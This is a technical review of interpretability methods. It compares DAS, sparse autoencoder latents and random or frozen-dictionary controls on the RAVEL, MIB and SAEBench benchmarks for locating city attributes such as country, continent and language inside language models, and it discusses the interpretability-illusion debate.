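Researchers can run an interchange intervention on this program as well as on the language model. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is about Tokyo. If they overwrite the program's country with Japan, it still outputs "Europe", because step 3 uses only the continent, but if they overwrite the continent with Asia, it outputs "Asia". These outputs are the labels. A method's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of prompt pairs on which the language model gives the program's output after the swap.

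Because the program looks up country and continent separately, the entailment objection to the Isolation score applies here too.

Half of the base prompts ask for the target attribute and half ask for one of the other two. The accuracy is therefore close to a Disentangle score for three attributes:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Cause} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Isolation}$$

As with the Disentangle score, about 50% is what a method gets for swapping nothing or everything.

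Half of the source prompts query a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are RAVEL's Wikipedia sentences, which query no attribute. The Wikipedia sentences are harder because the source run contains no answer that could match the expected output. When *MIB* applied DAS to the country variable in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was high at layers 18 and 19 with source prompts that query an attribute and generally lower with Wikipedia sentences. Swapping in the whole vector from Wikipedia sentences gave around 50% accuracy or less at every layer.

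At each layer, the benchmark tests two positions, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and keeps the better one. Huang and colleagues used only the city's token. A score on the newer benchmark can therefore come from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer, so the benchmark is a somewhat different test of how the model stores facts about a city.

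### DAS, neurons and SAE latents on the same pairs

*MIB* compares five methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the methods train the same kind of mask on the same counterfactual pairs, one over neurons, one over principal components and one over SAE latents. The fourth is DAS, and the fifth swaps the whole vector. Gemma answered 70.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama 66.5%, before *MIB* filtered out the ones they got wrong.

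The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and every SAE swap adds back the base vector's reconstruction error. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best layer, with the average over layers in parentheses.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 (75) | 67 (57) | 70 (62) | 83 (75) | 64 (58) | 70 (63) |
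| Mask on neurons | 71 (66) | 65 (53) | 58 (54) | 80 (68) | 59 (53) | 64 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 70 (63) | 53 (47) | 56 (50) | 74 (62) | 54 (48) | 57 (53) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 72 (64) | 56 (49) | 59 (53) | 72 (64) | 57 (50) | 57 (55) |
| Whole vector | 62 (48) | 57 (49) | 56 (45) | 62 (53) | 53 (47) | 57 (47) |

At the best layer, DAS beats the SAE by 7 to 13 points on every attribute in both models. All the masks were trained on the same labels as DAS, so a classifier that picked the wrong latents can no longer explain the SAE's lower scores.

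Averaged over layers, the neurons also beat the SAE on all six comparisons, by 1 to 4 points. At the best layer, the SAE is one point ahead for continent and language in Gemma, but nine points behind for country. Its layer averages are all slightly higher than those of principal components.

For country and language, the SAE does little or no better than swapping the whole vector. Its best score for country in Gemma is one point lower than the whole vector's, and the two tie for language in Llama. The difference is clear only for continent, where it is ten points in both models. The combined accuracy doesn't show whether these SAE features often change the target attribute but also disturb the others, or do neither.

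The DAS scores are modest too. If half the non-target prompts ask about the continent and half about the language, a country feature that always changes the continent but is otherwise perfect would score 75% on pairs of cities from different continents. DAS scores 67% in Gemma and 64% in Llama, so entailment between country and continent probably explains only part of the shortfall. The baselines were not exhaustively tuned, and DAS was trained for a single pass through the data. For country in Gemma, DAS beats a mask on plain neurons by only two points at the best layer.

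The same ranking appears on two multiple-choice tasks, so the weakness of the SAE latents is not limited to facts about cities. In both tasks, the variable is the position of the correct answer in the list. On simple questions about the colours of objects, the best scores in Gemma were 93 for DAS, 84 for neurons and 65 for the SAE. On grade-school science questions, they were 88, 80 and 70.

DAS no longer led on two-digit addition in Gemma, where the variable is the carried 1. Its best score was 35, against 44 for the SAE, but all the methods were at chance. In Llama, DAS seemed to locate the carry when the two sums in each pair were chosen to differ in it, but failed completely when the sums were random. *MIB* attributes the apparent success to the tens digit of the answer, which changed whenever the carry did in the chosen pairs. DAS can find a subspace for any variable that its counterfactual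 pairs do not distinguish from the target. For cities, the prompts about language and continent rule out only those two attributes as substitutes.

### The RAVEL test in SAEBench

*MIB* takes its SAEs from public collections, but Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 of their own, in seven designs, to find out which properties of an SAE matter. Most of their analysis concerns layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their RAVEL test covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). From the full dataset, they keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate.

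For each attribute, a multi-task mask (MDBM) selects which latents to copy at the entity's last token. The decoded vector goes into the base run without the reconstruction error. The score is the mean of Cause and Isolation on 3,000 separate test examples.

The benchmark also includes a supervised reference score of 0.87, from combining MDAS and MDBM, which Karvonen and colleagues call a skyline. It is an estimate of what supervision can achieve, not a mathematical maximum, because they judged training convergence by eye and another supervised method might do better.

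The reference score of 0.87 is above the DAS scores of 64% to 85% in the other benchmark. Several differences could contribute, including the Nobel laureates, the selection of well-known entities and ten passes through the training data instead of one, so neither benchmark's scores can be used as a ceiling for the other.

### Sparsity, width and nested dictionaries

RAVEL scores in SAEBench rose as SAEs became less sparse. They were highest with an L0 above 400, but researchers usually train SAEs with an L0 of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on active latents forces the SAE to combine several concepts in each latent, as the theory of absorption would predict.

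Better reconstruction may be part of the explanation too. Without the error term, whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the altered run. A denser SAE usually reconstructs more of the vector, which would help preserve information about the other attributes even if the latents were no better separated. It also has more active latents on each token for the mask to select from.

Lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to understand, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests. The SAEs that score best on RAVEL are thus denser than those a researcher would normally choose to interpret.

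At an L0 of roughly 40 to 200, the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on RAVEL, on tests of absorption, and on a test of whether single latents match known concepts. Above 200, they often lost this advantage. Every other design beat the standard ReLU SAE on RAVEL, which agrees with what Makelov and colleagues found when they replaced standard SAEs with newer types on the names task.

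The Matryoshka SAEs led on RAVEL even though they reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK SAEs. Reconstruction quality at a given sparsity, the usual measure for new designs, was therefore a poor guide to how well the latents separate attributes. A RAVEL score alone cannot confirm that reduced absorption explains the Matryoshka SAEs' lead, and Jin and colleagues object that there is no clear theoretical explanation for why the Matryoshka design would prevent splitting and absorption.

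Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe. But as dictionaries grew, most designs scored worse on measures of how well concepts are separated, and only Matryoshka improved.

The clearest evidence for this decline comes from tests other than RAVEL. One measures absorption with first letters of words. Another trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, then removes the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier can still recognise the profession. If a larger SAE spreads a concept over more latents, removing a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. RAVEL's mask can include any number of latents, so feature splitting should do less harm there, and newer results suggest that it does.

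### Scores from repeated training runs

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (October 2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues used the SAEBench test on BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK applies the limit of a TopK SAE to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. They trained each SAE five times with different random seeds and tried two target L0 values for each size. The table shows the better average, with the standard deviation over seeds.

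| Latents | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.729 ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.003 |
| 65,536 | 0.745 ± 0.005 | 0.737 ± 0.004 |
| 131,072 | 0.751 ± 0.003 | 0.739 ± 0.002 |
| 524,288 | 0.748 ± 0.004 | 0.743 ± 0.003 |

Both designs improve a little with size and then level off. BatchTopK does not get worse on RAVEL as it grows, whereas most designs do on the wider set of separation measures in SAEBench. The Matryoshka SAEs match BatchTopK at the smallest size and trail it at the others by up to 0.012, which is more than the typical variation between seeds.

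The two sets of SAEs differ in too many ways to say why. Vafaii and colleagues trained their SAEs on 50 million tokens, a tenth of the amount used in SAEBench. That gap may matter less than its size suggests, because Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs had reached most of their final performance on many tests by that point.

Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations first, which is a bigger obstacle to comparison. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. In the original residual stream, an SAE reduces its reconstruction error most by capturing the directions that vary most. After whitening, directions that originally varied little count as much as any other, including those that varied too little for the SAE to learn. If an attribute lies along such a direction, whitening could raise the score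 without any change to the SAE's design.

A Gemma Scope SAE with 524,288 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens and tested on its original, unwhitened kind of input, scored 0.7555. This is close to BatchTopK's 0.748 at the same size, but the two SAEs differ in design, preprocessing and training data, so the comparison shows little about the effect of any one of these factors.

### Letting latents compete to explain a vector

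The paper's main purpose was to test BeFOND, a sparse dictionary without an encoder. A ReLU encoder calculates each latent from one projection of the activation vector, independently of the other latents. This causes errors when decoder directions overlap. For example, the vector for Seoul might point partly along a "Japan" direction just because that direction resembles the one for South Korea.

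BeFOND estimates the probability $r_i$ that each latent is present and revises all the estimates together over ten steps. At each step, the evidence for latent $i$ falls by an amount that depends on the latents it overlaps with. If the noise has equal variance in every direction, that amount is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j$$

Once "South Korea" accounts for most of the Seoul vector, little evidence remains for "Japan". Vafaii and colleagues analyze a simple model with independent on-or-off features. They prove that when a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single projection can give the exact probability that the feature is on. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once their threshold is fixed, but not TopK SAEs, where a latent's activity depends on how it ranks against the others.

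BeFOND's RAVEL score, averaged over three seeds, rose from 0.786 with 16,384 latents to 0.827 with 524,288. At the largest size, it had a Cause score of 0.800 and an Isolation score of 0.854, while BatchTopK had 0.719 and 0.776. BeFOND therefore changed the target attribute more often than BatchTopK did, and changed the other attributes less often.

Repeated inference alone is not enough, since an alternative that also revises its estimates step by step but learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser scored only 0.685 at the largest size. BeFOND instead uses a learning rule designed to learn rare features as quickly as common ones, which could help with countries that seldom appear in the training text. However, Vafaii and colleagues changed several of BeFOND's settings as the dictionary grew, so its improvement with size may partly reflect those choices.

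A score of 0.827 would be about 0.04 below the supervised reference of 0.87, compared with about 0.12 below for the best BatchTopK SAE. The 0.04 gap is the narrowest for any unsupervised dictionary in these benchmarks, but it compares scores from two separate studies. The reference score comes from SAEBench, and there is no supervised subspace trained on the same whitened vectors. A dictionary of half a million latents also gives the mask far more combinations to fit, and measuring how much that helps would require a control with as many random directions.

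### How many latents make up a country feature

A mask can score well without finding a compact feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) counted the latents that masks select for the country of a city. They used three SAEBench SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents, and started from 5,000 base records.

| SAE | Latents in the mask | Share of the dictionary | Active in at least eight contexts |
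|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 19.7% | 7,715 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 4.3% | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 5.6% | 1,750 |

The second column is the size of the finished mask, which includes the latents needed for every pair of cities. A single swap changes far fewer, because different cities activate different latents and most of those in the mask are inactive for both cities. In a TopK SAE with 80 active latents per token, one swap can change at most 160, whatever the size of the mask.

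The last column shows how many of the selected latents were active often enough for Hoang and colleagues to study their effects. Between 40% and 59% were not. A latent that responds to only a few prompts contributes little to the training loss, so its place in the mask is weak evidence that it is related to countries. The counts therefore show how many latents the procedure selects, not necessarily how many encode a country.

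Even so, the contrast with DAS is large. In *MIB*, DAS uses 288 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, while each of the three masks contains more latents than the stream has dimensions. Before the eight-context filter, the latents' decoder directions could in principle span the entire stream, so the mask alone need not confine the country to a smaller part of it. The SAE's contribution is sparsity within each swap. With thousands of latents in the mask, a researcher also loses much of the benefit of reading each one's description.

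Hoang and colleagues then removed selected latents one at a time in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. They compared each result with the SAE's full reconstruction of the same vector, so reconstruction error could not distort the measured effect. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents selected for countries had more structured effects than latents for tasks such as copying a sequence of words, but their effects still typically spread over several directions. A mask can still work because it swaps many latents at once and training adjusts the whole set. An individual latent from that set is less dependable, since removing it can have different effects on different prompts.

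## Controls with random dictionaries and checks on the scores

When an SAE scores 0.7 on RAVEL, a trained mask has selected latents that, swapped together, change one attribute more than the others. Training might produce such a mask from any large set of directions, even if the SAE had learned nothing about attributes. A fair test therefore needs to run the same procedure on a null dictionary, which has no learned features.

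Random directions can together approximate a target direction even when no single one does. If we draw 73,728 random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the best one has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given target direction, such as one that encodes the country. But the sum of the 1,000 best-aligned directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.86, because their components along the target add up while the rest largely cancel.

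A mask in a real swap has less freedom because each token has only 160 active latents, so the mask can change at most 320 for any one pair. The best selection from 320 random directions reaches only about 0.23. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a mask does with a random dictionary.

### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

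- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

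The experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs with 131,072 latents at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. The RAVEL evaluation used a trained binary mask over the latents, as in SAEBench. The table gives the mean of the Cause and Isolation scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

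| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma layer 12 | RAVEL, Gemma layer 12 | RAVEL, Gemma layer 19 | RAVEL, Llama layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder matches trained SAEs on RAVEL, although Korznikov and colleagues draw that conclusion about their baselines generally. They ran 30 significance tests on RAVEL scores, covering two SAE designs, three sites and five restricted versions (they tried two ways of drawing the random directions for the fully frozen ones). The trained SAE had a significant advantage in 20 of the 24 tests on fully frozen encoders or decoders, but in none of the six on soft-frozen decoders.

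Even the tie with the soft-frozen decoder is imprecise. At layer 12, the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds, about ten times what Vafaii and colleagues found for their BatchTopK SAEs. The true difference could therefore be about 0.1 in either direction.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder matters most for the argument because it is the only baseline that ties with the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that the soft-frozen SAE cannot have learned meaningful directions.

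However, the calculation covers only an exact match between a decoder direction and a feature. A direction at the limit of the constraint has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. If $u$ points almost exactly along the country direction, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that direction, far above the 0.09 of the best random one. Ten such latents with different starting directions add up to a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.92, and the mask can swap ten latents together. The encoder is also free to learn. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random dictionary.

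Tightening the constraint lowered the scores only slowly. The RAVEL score fell from 0.728 at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.681 at 0.95. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached most of its final explained variance while its decoder directions were still close to their starting values. If ordinary training also makes small adjustments to many random directions, a tie between the ordinary SAE and the baseline is unsurprising. Such training would still be a problem for anyone who wants to read each latent as one concept, even if groups of latents carry useful information.

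The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control for testing whether the learned directions matter. At layer 12, the trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs score 0.16 and 0.13 higher, respectively, than their frozen-decoder versions. Part of this advantage may come from better reconstruction, since the frozen decoder reproduces only about half as much of the variance. SAEBench's RAVEL test doesn't add the missing part back, so the altered run loses information about the city.

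Reconstruction can't explain every difference in the scores. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the random decoder directions to match the activations' covariance, the frozen decoder explained 57% of the variance, more than the 47.5% for the frozen encoder, but it scored lower on RAVEL (0.554 against 0.641). A comparison that adds the reconstruction error back for every SAE would show how much the learned directions contribute to separating attributes.

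### Sites where all the SAEs score about one half

At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, all the SAEs score close to 0.5, which is also the score for changing nothing, possibly because an SAE can reach that score without learning useful features. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama, from a failed training run, scored 0.485 on RAVEL even though it explained none of the variance and its latents predicted concepts no better than chance.

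Latents that carry no information can't transfer the source city's attributes, so the Cause score must have been close to zero, except for pairs of cities that share a value. The Isolation score must then have been close to 0.97. If the error term was left out, as in SAEBench, the model answered nearly all these questions correctly without its original vector for the city. The model had probably passed the city's attributes to later tokens by layer 16, as Chaudhary and Geiger found in the later layers of GPT-2 small.

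We can learn little about the SAEs from a tie at such a site, because even a perfect dictionary might not score much higher. Running DAS at the same site would help check whether a higher score is possible. If DAS scored 0.9 where trained and random SAEs both scored 0.5, the attributes would be available there and the SAEs would have failed to separate them. If DAS also scored 0.5, the site would be unsuitable for the test. Korznikov and colleagues did not include DAS.

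Where a random dictionary ties with a trained one at a suitable site, the RAVEL score does not support the claim that the trained latents carry attributes. The claim could still be true, because the mask may be able to assemble a good intervention from either dictionary even if only the trained one has a latent for each country. Testing single latents or very small groups could distinguish the two dictionaries, because the mask would be much less able to compensate for poor directions.

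### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover the known features of artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them, with random positive strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a high cosine similarity with it.

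When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so they were recoverable from the data.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real SAEs behave similarly, they are more likely to recover a feature for the United States than one for a country that the training text rarely mentions.

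The features in this test occur independently, which in theory should make recovery easier, but the test has 32 features per dimension, and nobody knows whether language models do too. TopK's success also did not carry over to real Gemma activations, where frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained SAE as frozen versions of the other designs. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features, but its recovery rates can't be applied to country or language.

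### Noise in the SAEBench metrics

A benchmark can also mislead if its scores change from run to run or fail to track quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six SAEBench metrics for these problems. He is also a co-author of SAEBench and led the earlier work on absorption. He used three tests:

1. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference had to come from the metric.
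2. He scored SAEs repeatedly during training, to see whether the scores rose and whether they distinguished one SAE from another.
3. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, and checked whether the SAEs that recovered more features also scored higher.

The table gives the main results. The spread is the standard deviation over reruns as a share of the score. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the differences between four SAEs with the fluctuations from one training checkpoint to the next. The last column is the rank correlation between the score and how closely the SAE's directions match the known features.

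| Metric | Spread over reruns | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets | 0.2% | 5.4 to 6.6 | Not tested separately |
| Probing on 5 datasets | 0.3% to 1.2% | 2.8 to 4.2 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.2% | 2.6 | Not testable |
| Written descriptions of latents | 0.5% | 1.8 | Not testable |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 3% to 7% | 1.5 to 3.9 | −0.64 to 0.65 |
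| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 3% to 39% | 1.1 to 3.9 | −0.03 to 0.60 |

The last two metrics remove a fixed number of latents and measure how this affects trained classifiers. Chanin recommends against using either. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. A perfect dictionary, built from the known features, also scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

RAVEL did much better on the tests that applied to it. Its combined score rose with training and varied so little between reruns that a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is unlikely to be rerun noise. It was also one of only seven scores out of 34 that distinguished four closely related Matryoshka SAEs more clearly than expected by chance.

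Cause and Isolation each vary much more than their mean does. On the main SAE, their standard deviations were 0.019 and 0.018, while their mean had a standard deviation of 0.001. That figure would have been about 0.013 if the two had varied independently, so they must move in opposite directions. Some masks change the target more often but also disturb the other attributes more often. A difference in Cause between two single runs needs to be about 0.075 to be reliable.

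This evidence on RAVEL is limited to Gemma-2-2B because SAEBench's software includes RAVEL data only for that model. Korznikov and colleagues must therefore have prepared their Llama data separately. Chanin also couldn't compare RAVEL scores with known features, since the test requires a real language model that answers questions, so a stable score could still measure the wrong thing.

He also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong one, and its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with random weights and a similar L0 scored 0.291. These controls are easy to beat because their output does not describe the city. The frozen-decoder SAE of Korznikov and colleagues is a harder test because its encoder learns to use the random directions. It scored about 0.56 at the same layer.

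### Transfer or ablation

Papers disagree about what SAEBench's RAVEL test does to the latents. Chanin describes it in an appendix as finding latents whose removal (ablation) changes the answer. Karvonen and colleagues, who built the test, describe a transfer in which the mask copies latent values from Tokyo to Paris. Korznikov and colleagues also describe this transfer.

In the original description, Karvonen and colleagues explicitly contrast RAVEL with SCR and TPP, which set latents to zero, so RAVEL does not. SCR and TPP are also the tests that use probes. SAEBench's RAVEL test does not include the classifier that Huang and colleagues used to choose latents. The appendix also swaps two of the score names. "Disentangle" is the combined score, because 0.706 is the mean of 0.676 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation.

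According to Karvonen and colleagues, changing a few important latents can be enough to alter the model's answer, even if the concept is spread over many more. Ablation, however, removes a concept only if the chosen latents include all those that represent it. A successful RAVEL swap is therefore evidence that the chosen latents can control the answer, but not that the mask includes every latent involved.

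### Latents that point the right way but never activate

Matching decoder directions to known features can also overstate what an SAE has learned. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a toy network trained to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. The network represents 22 of the features well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional vectors, one with four active latents per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

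For each feature $i$, Bal took the latent $j$ with the best-aligned decoder direction, presented inputs that contained only feature $i$, and set the latent to zero. The ablation specificity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{average drop in the network's output for feature } i}{\text{average absolute change in its outputs for the other features}}$$

If removing a latent lowers the target output by 0.5 and changes the others by 0.004 on average, the specificity is 125. A value near 1 means the target changed about as much as the others. Specificity resembles Cause and Isolation combined, but it measures how much the outputs change rather than how often an answer changes.

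In the first run, the median specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and zero for the poor one. The zero scores came from latents that never activated when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. The good SAE had 2 such latents among its 22 matches, and the poor one had 17.

Bal describes the 17 as up to 77% of features that pass the usual standard for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The detailed results report only one of them above that standard, at 0.92, so most were poor matches to begin with. A rerun with a fully repeatable training procedure gives a more useful estimate:

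| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched latents that never activated | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| 95% interval for the median | 107.0 to 167.4 | 22.0 to 105.9 |

The poor SAE matched only about 11% of the features in earlier runs, so these rates depend on the training run. But inactive matches appeared in both SAEs, and those in the good SAE had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

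The explanation is that the toy network stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Since a latent can't be negative, it activated for one feature and stayed at zero for the other. Cosine matching ignores the sign, so it matched the latent to both features. Forcing the latent to a suitable value could still change the output for the second feature, even though the latent never activated for that feature naturally.

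An interchange intervention would expose this problem. If a latent is zero for every source city with the relevant attribute, the swap copies a zero and cannot transfer that attribute. Including that latent therefore doesn't improve a mask trained on counterfactual outputs. The risk is greater for researchers who choose latents by decoder direction alone. DAS coordinates can be negative, so a single direction can distinguish both features of an opposite pair, although swapping along it would transfer both.

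Bal also examined 83 concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a well-matched latent, and one of those latents never activated for its concept. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Which comparisons with DAS survive

Supervised subspaces still outperform SAE latents under these controls. Reconstruction error can't explain DAS's lead in *MIB*, because the benchmark adds that error back. A strong random baseline would suggest that training contributes less to the SAE's score, but it would not raise that score.

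The same applies to the supervised reference score of 0.87 in SAEBench. Trained BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.75, and the best soft-frozen decoder reached 0.78 with an L0 of 320. These gaps are far larger than the rerun noise that Chanin measured, though the scores come from separate studies. In GPT-2 small, the neurons served as a rough null baseline, and only DAS clearly beat them.

Claims about progress among SAEs have weaker support. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that most SAE designs separate concepts less well as they grow, and that Matryoshka SAEs are an exception. They based this partly on SCR, which should now count for little, but their absorption results still support it. Because the partly random decoder did as well as the trained one, small differences on RAVEL may not show that one SAE has learned better features, even if they are repeatable.

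BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK is more convincing because it held for both Cause and Isolation with dictionaries of the same size. However, BeFOND also lacks a random control.

DAS, which has far more trainable values than a mask, needs a null of its own.

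## Tests of whether supervised subspaces reflect the model

A random dictionary is a suitable control for an SAE because an SAE learns its dictionary. DAS learns its directions from counterfactual labels, so its control has to be a network, or part of one, that does not use the attribute. If DAS can find a subspace in that control that produces the right answers, a high score elsewhere does not show that the model relies on the subspace found there. Researchers have found such subspaces in a part of GPT-2 small that contributes little to the task and, with more flexible versions of DAS, in language models with random weights.

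### A direction that works by an unused route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how a swap can change the model's answer without changing the information it normally uses. They call this an interpretability illusion.

A swap along a single direction can change the answer only if the base and source vectors differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. A direction that carries the attribute meets both conditions. But so can the sum of two unrelated directions that each meet one of them:

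- A disconnected direction differs between the base and the source, but later layers ignore it.
- A dormant direction can affect the output, but it has almost the same value on all natural inputs.

Swapping along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect. Swapping along their sum moves the vector in the dormant direction, because the two vectors being swapped differ in the disconnected direction.

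Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

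| Direction swapped | Hidden vector after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source exceeds the base by $4/\sqrt2$ along the combined direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0). The second neuron now has the value 2, which no input produces, and contributes 4 to the output. The third neuron still has the base's value. From the output alone, one cannot distinguish this swap from the one that uses the third neuron.

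The same thing could happen with cities. One direction might vary with the country without affecting any later layer, while another might never vary on ordinary text but could still make the model answer "Japan". Their sum would have a high Cause score, and also a high Isolation score if the second direction affected only answers about the country. RAVEL could not detect the problem, because both scores depend only on the model's answers.

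### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. They used DAS to train two directions for the order of the two names, one on the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8 and one on the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token of the prompt.

Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons, but the matrix that follows them has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the MLP's output.

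The table's first measure is how much the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the correct name and the other name shrank, as a percentage of the original gap. A value above 100% means the model scores the other name higher on average. The second measure is the percentage of prompts on which the model's answer changed to the other name.

| What the swap copies | MLP neurons: gap reduction / answers changed | Residual stream: gap reduction / answers changed |
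|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| Entire vector | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the entire vector makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the second row for the residual stream removes only the part that has no effect on three particular attention heads. The order of the names determines which one these heads copy.

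The residual stream direction found by DAS also agrees with one that Makelov and colleagues calculated without DAS, the direction to which the same heads' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78. For random directions it would be below 0.04.

Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Using 100 directions instead of one made the illusion slightly stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, but its input from the residual stream still contains information about their order. The researchers therefore expect such directions in any MLP between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and another that reads it.

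### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it also rejects good directions. Their example is the third neuron in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the remainder alone, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the intended change.

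This figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the toy network's arithmetic gives the opposite. The rescaled test is still no more useful here, because the illusory direction has the same remainder apart from its length and would also pass. The toy network has only one output, so it cannot show whether the test works in a real MLP with 768 outputs.

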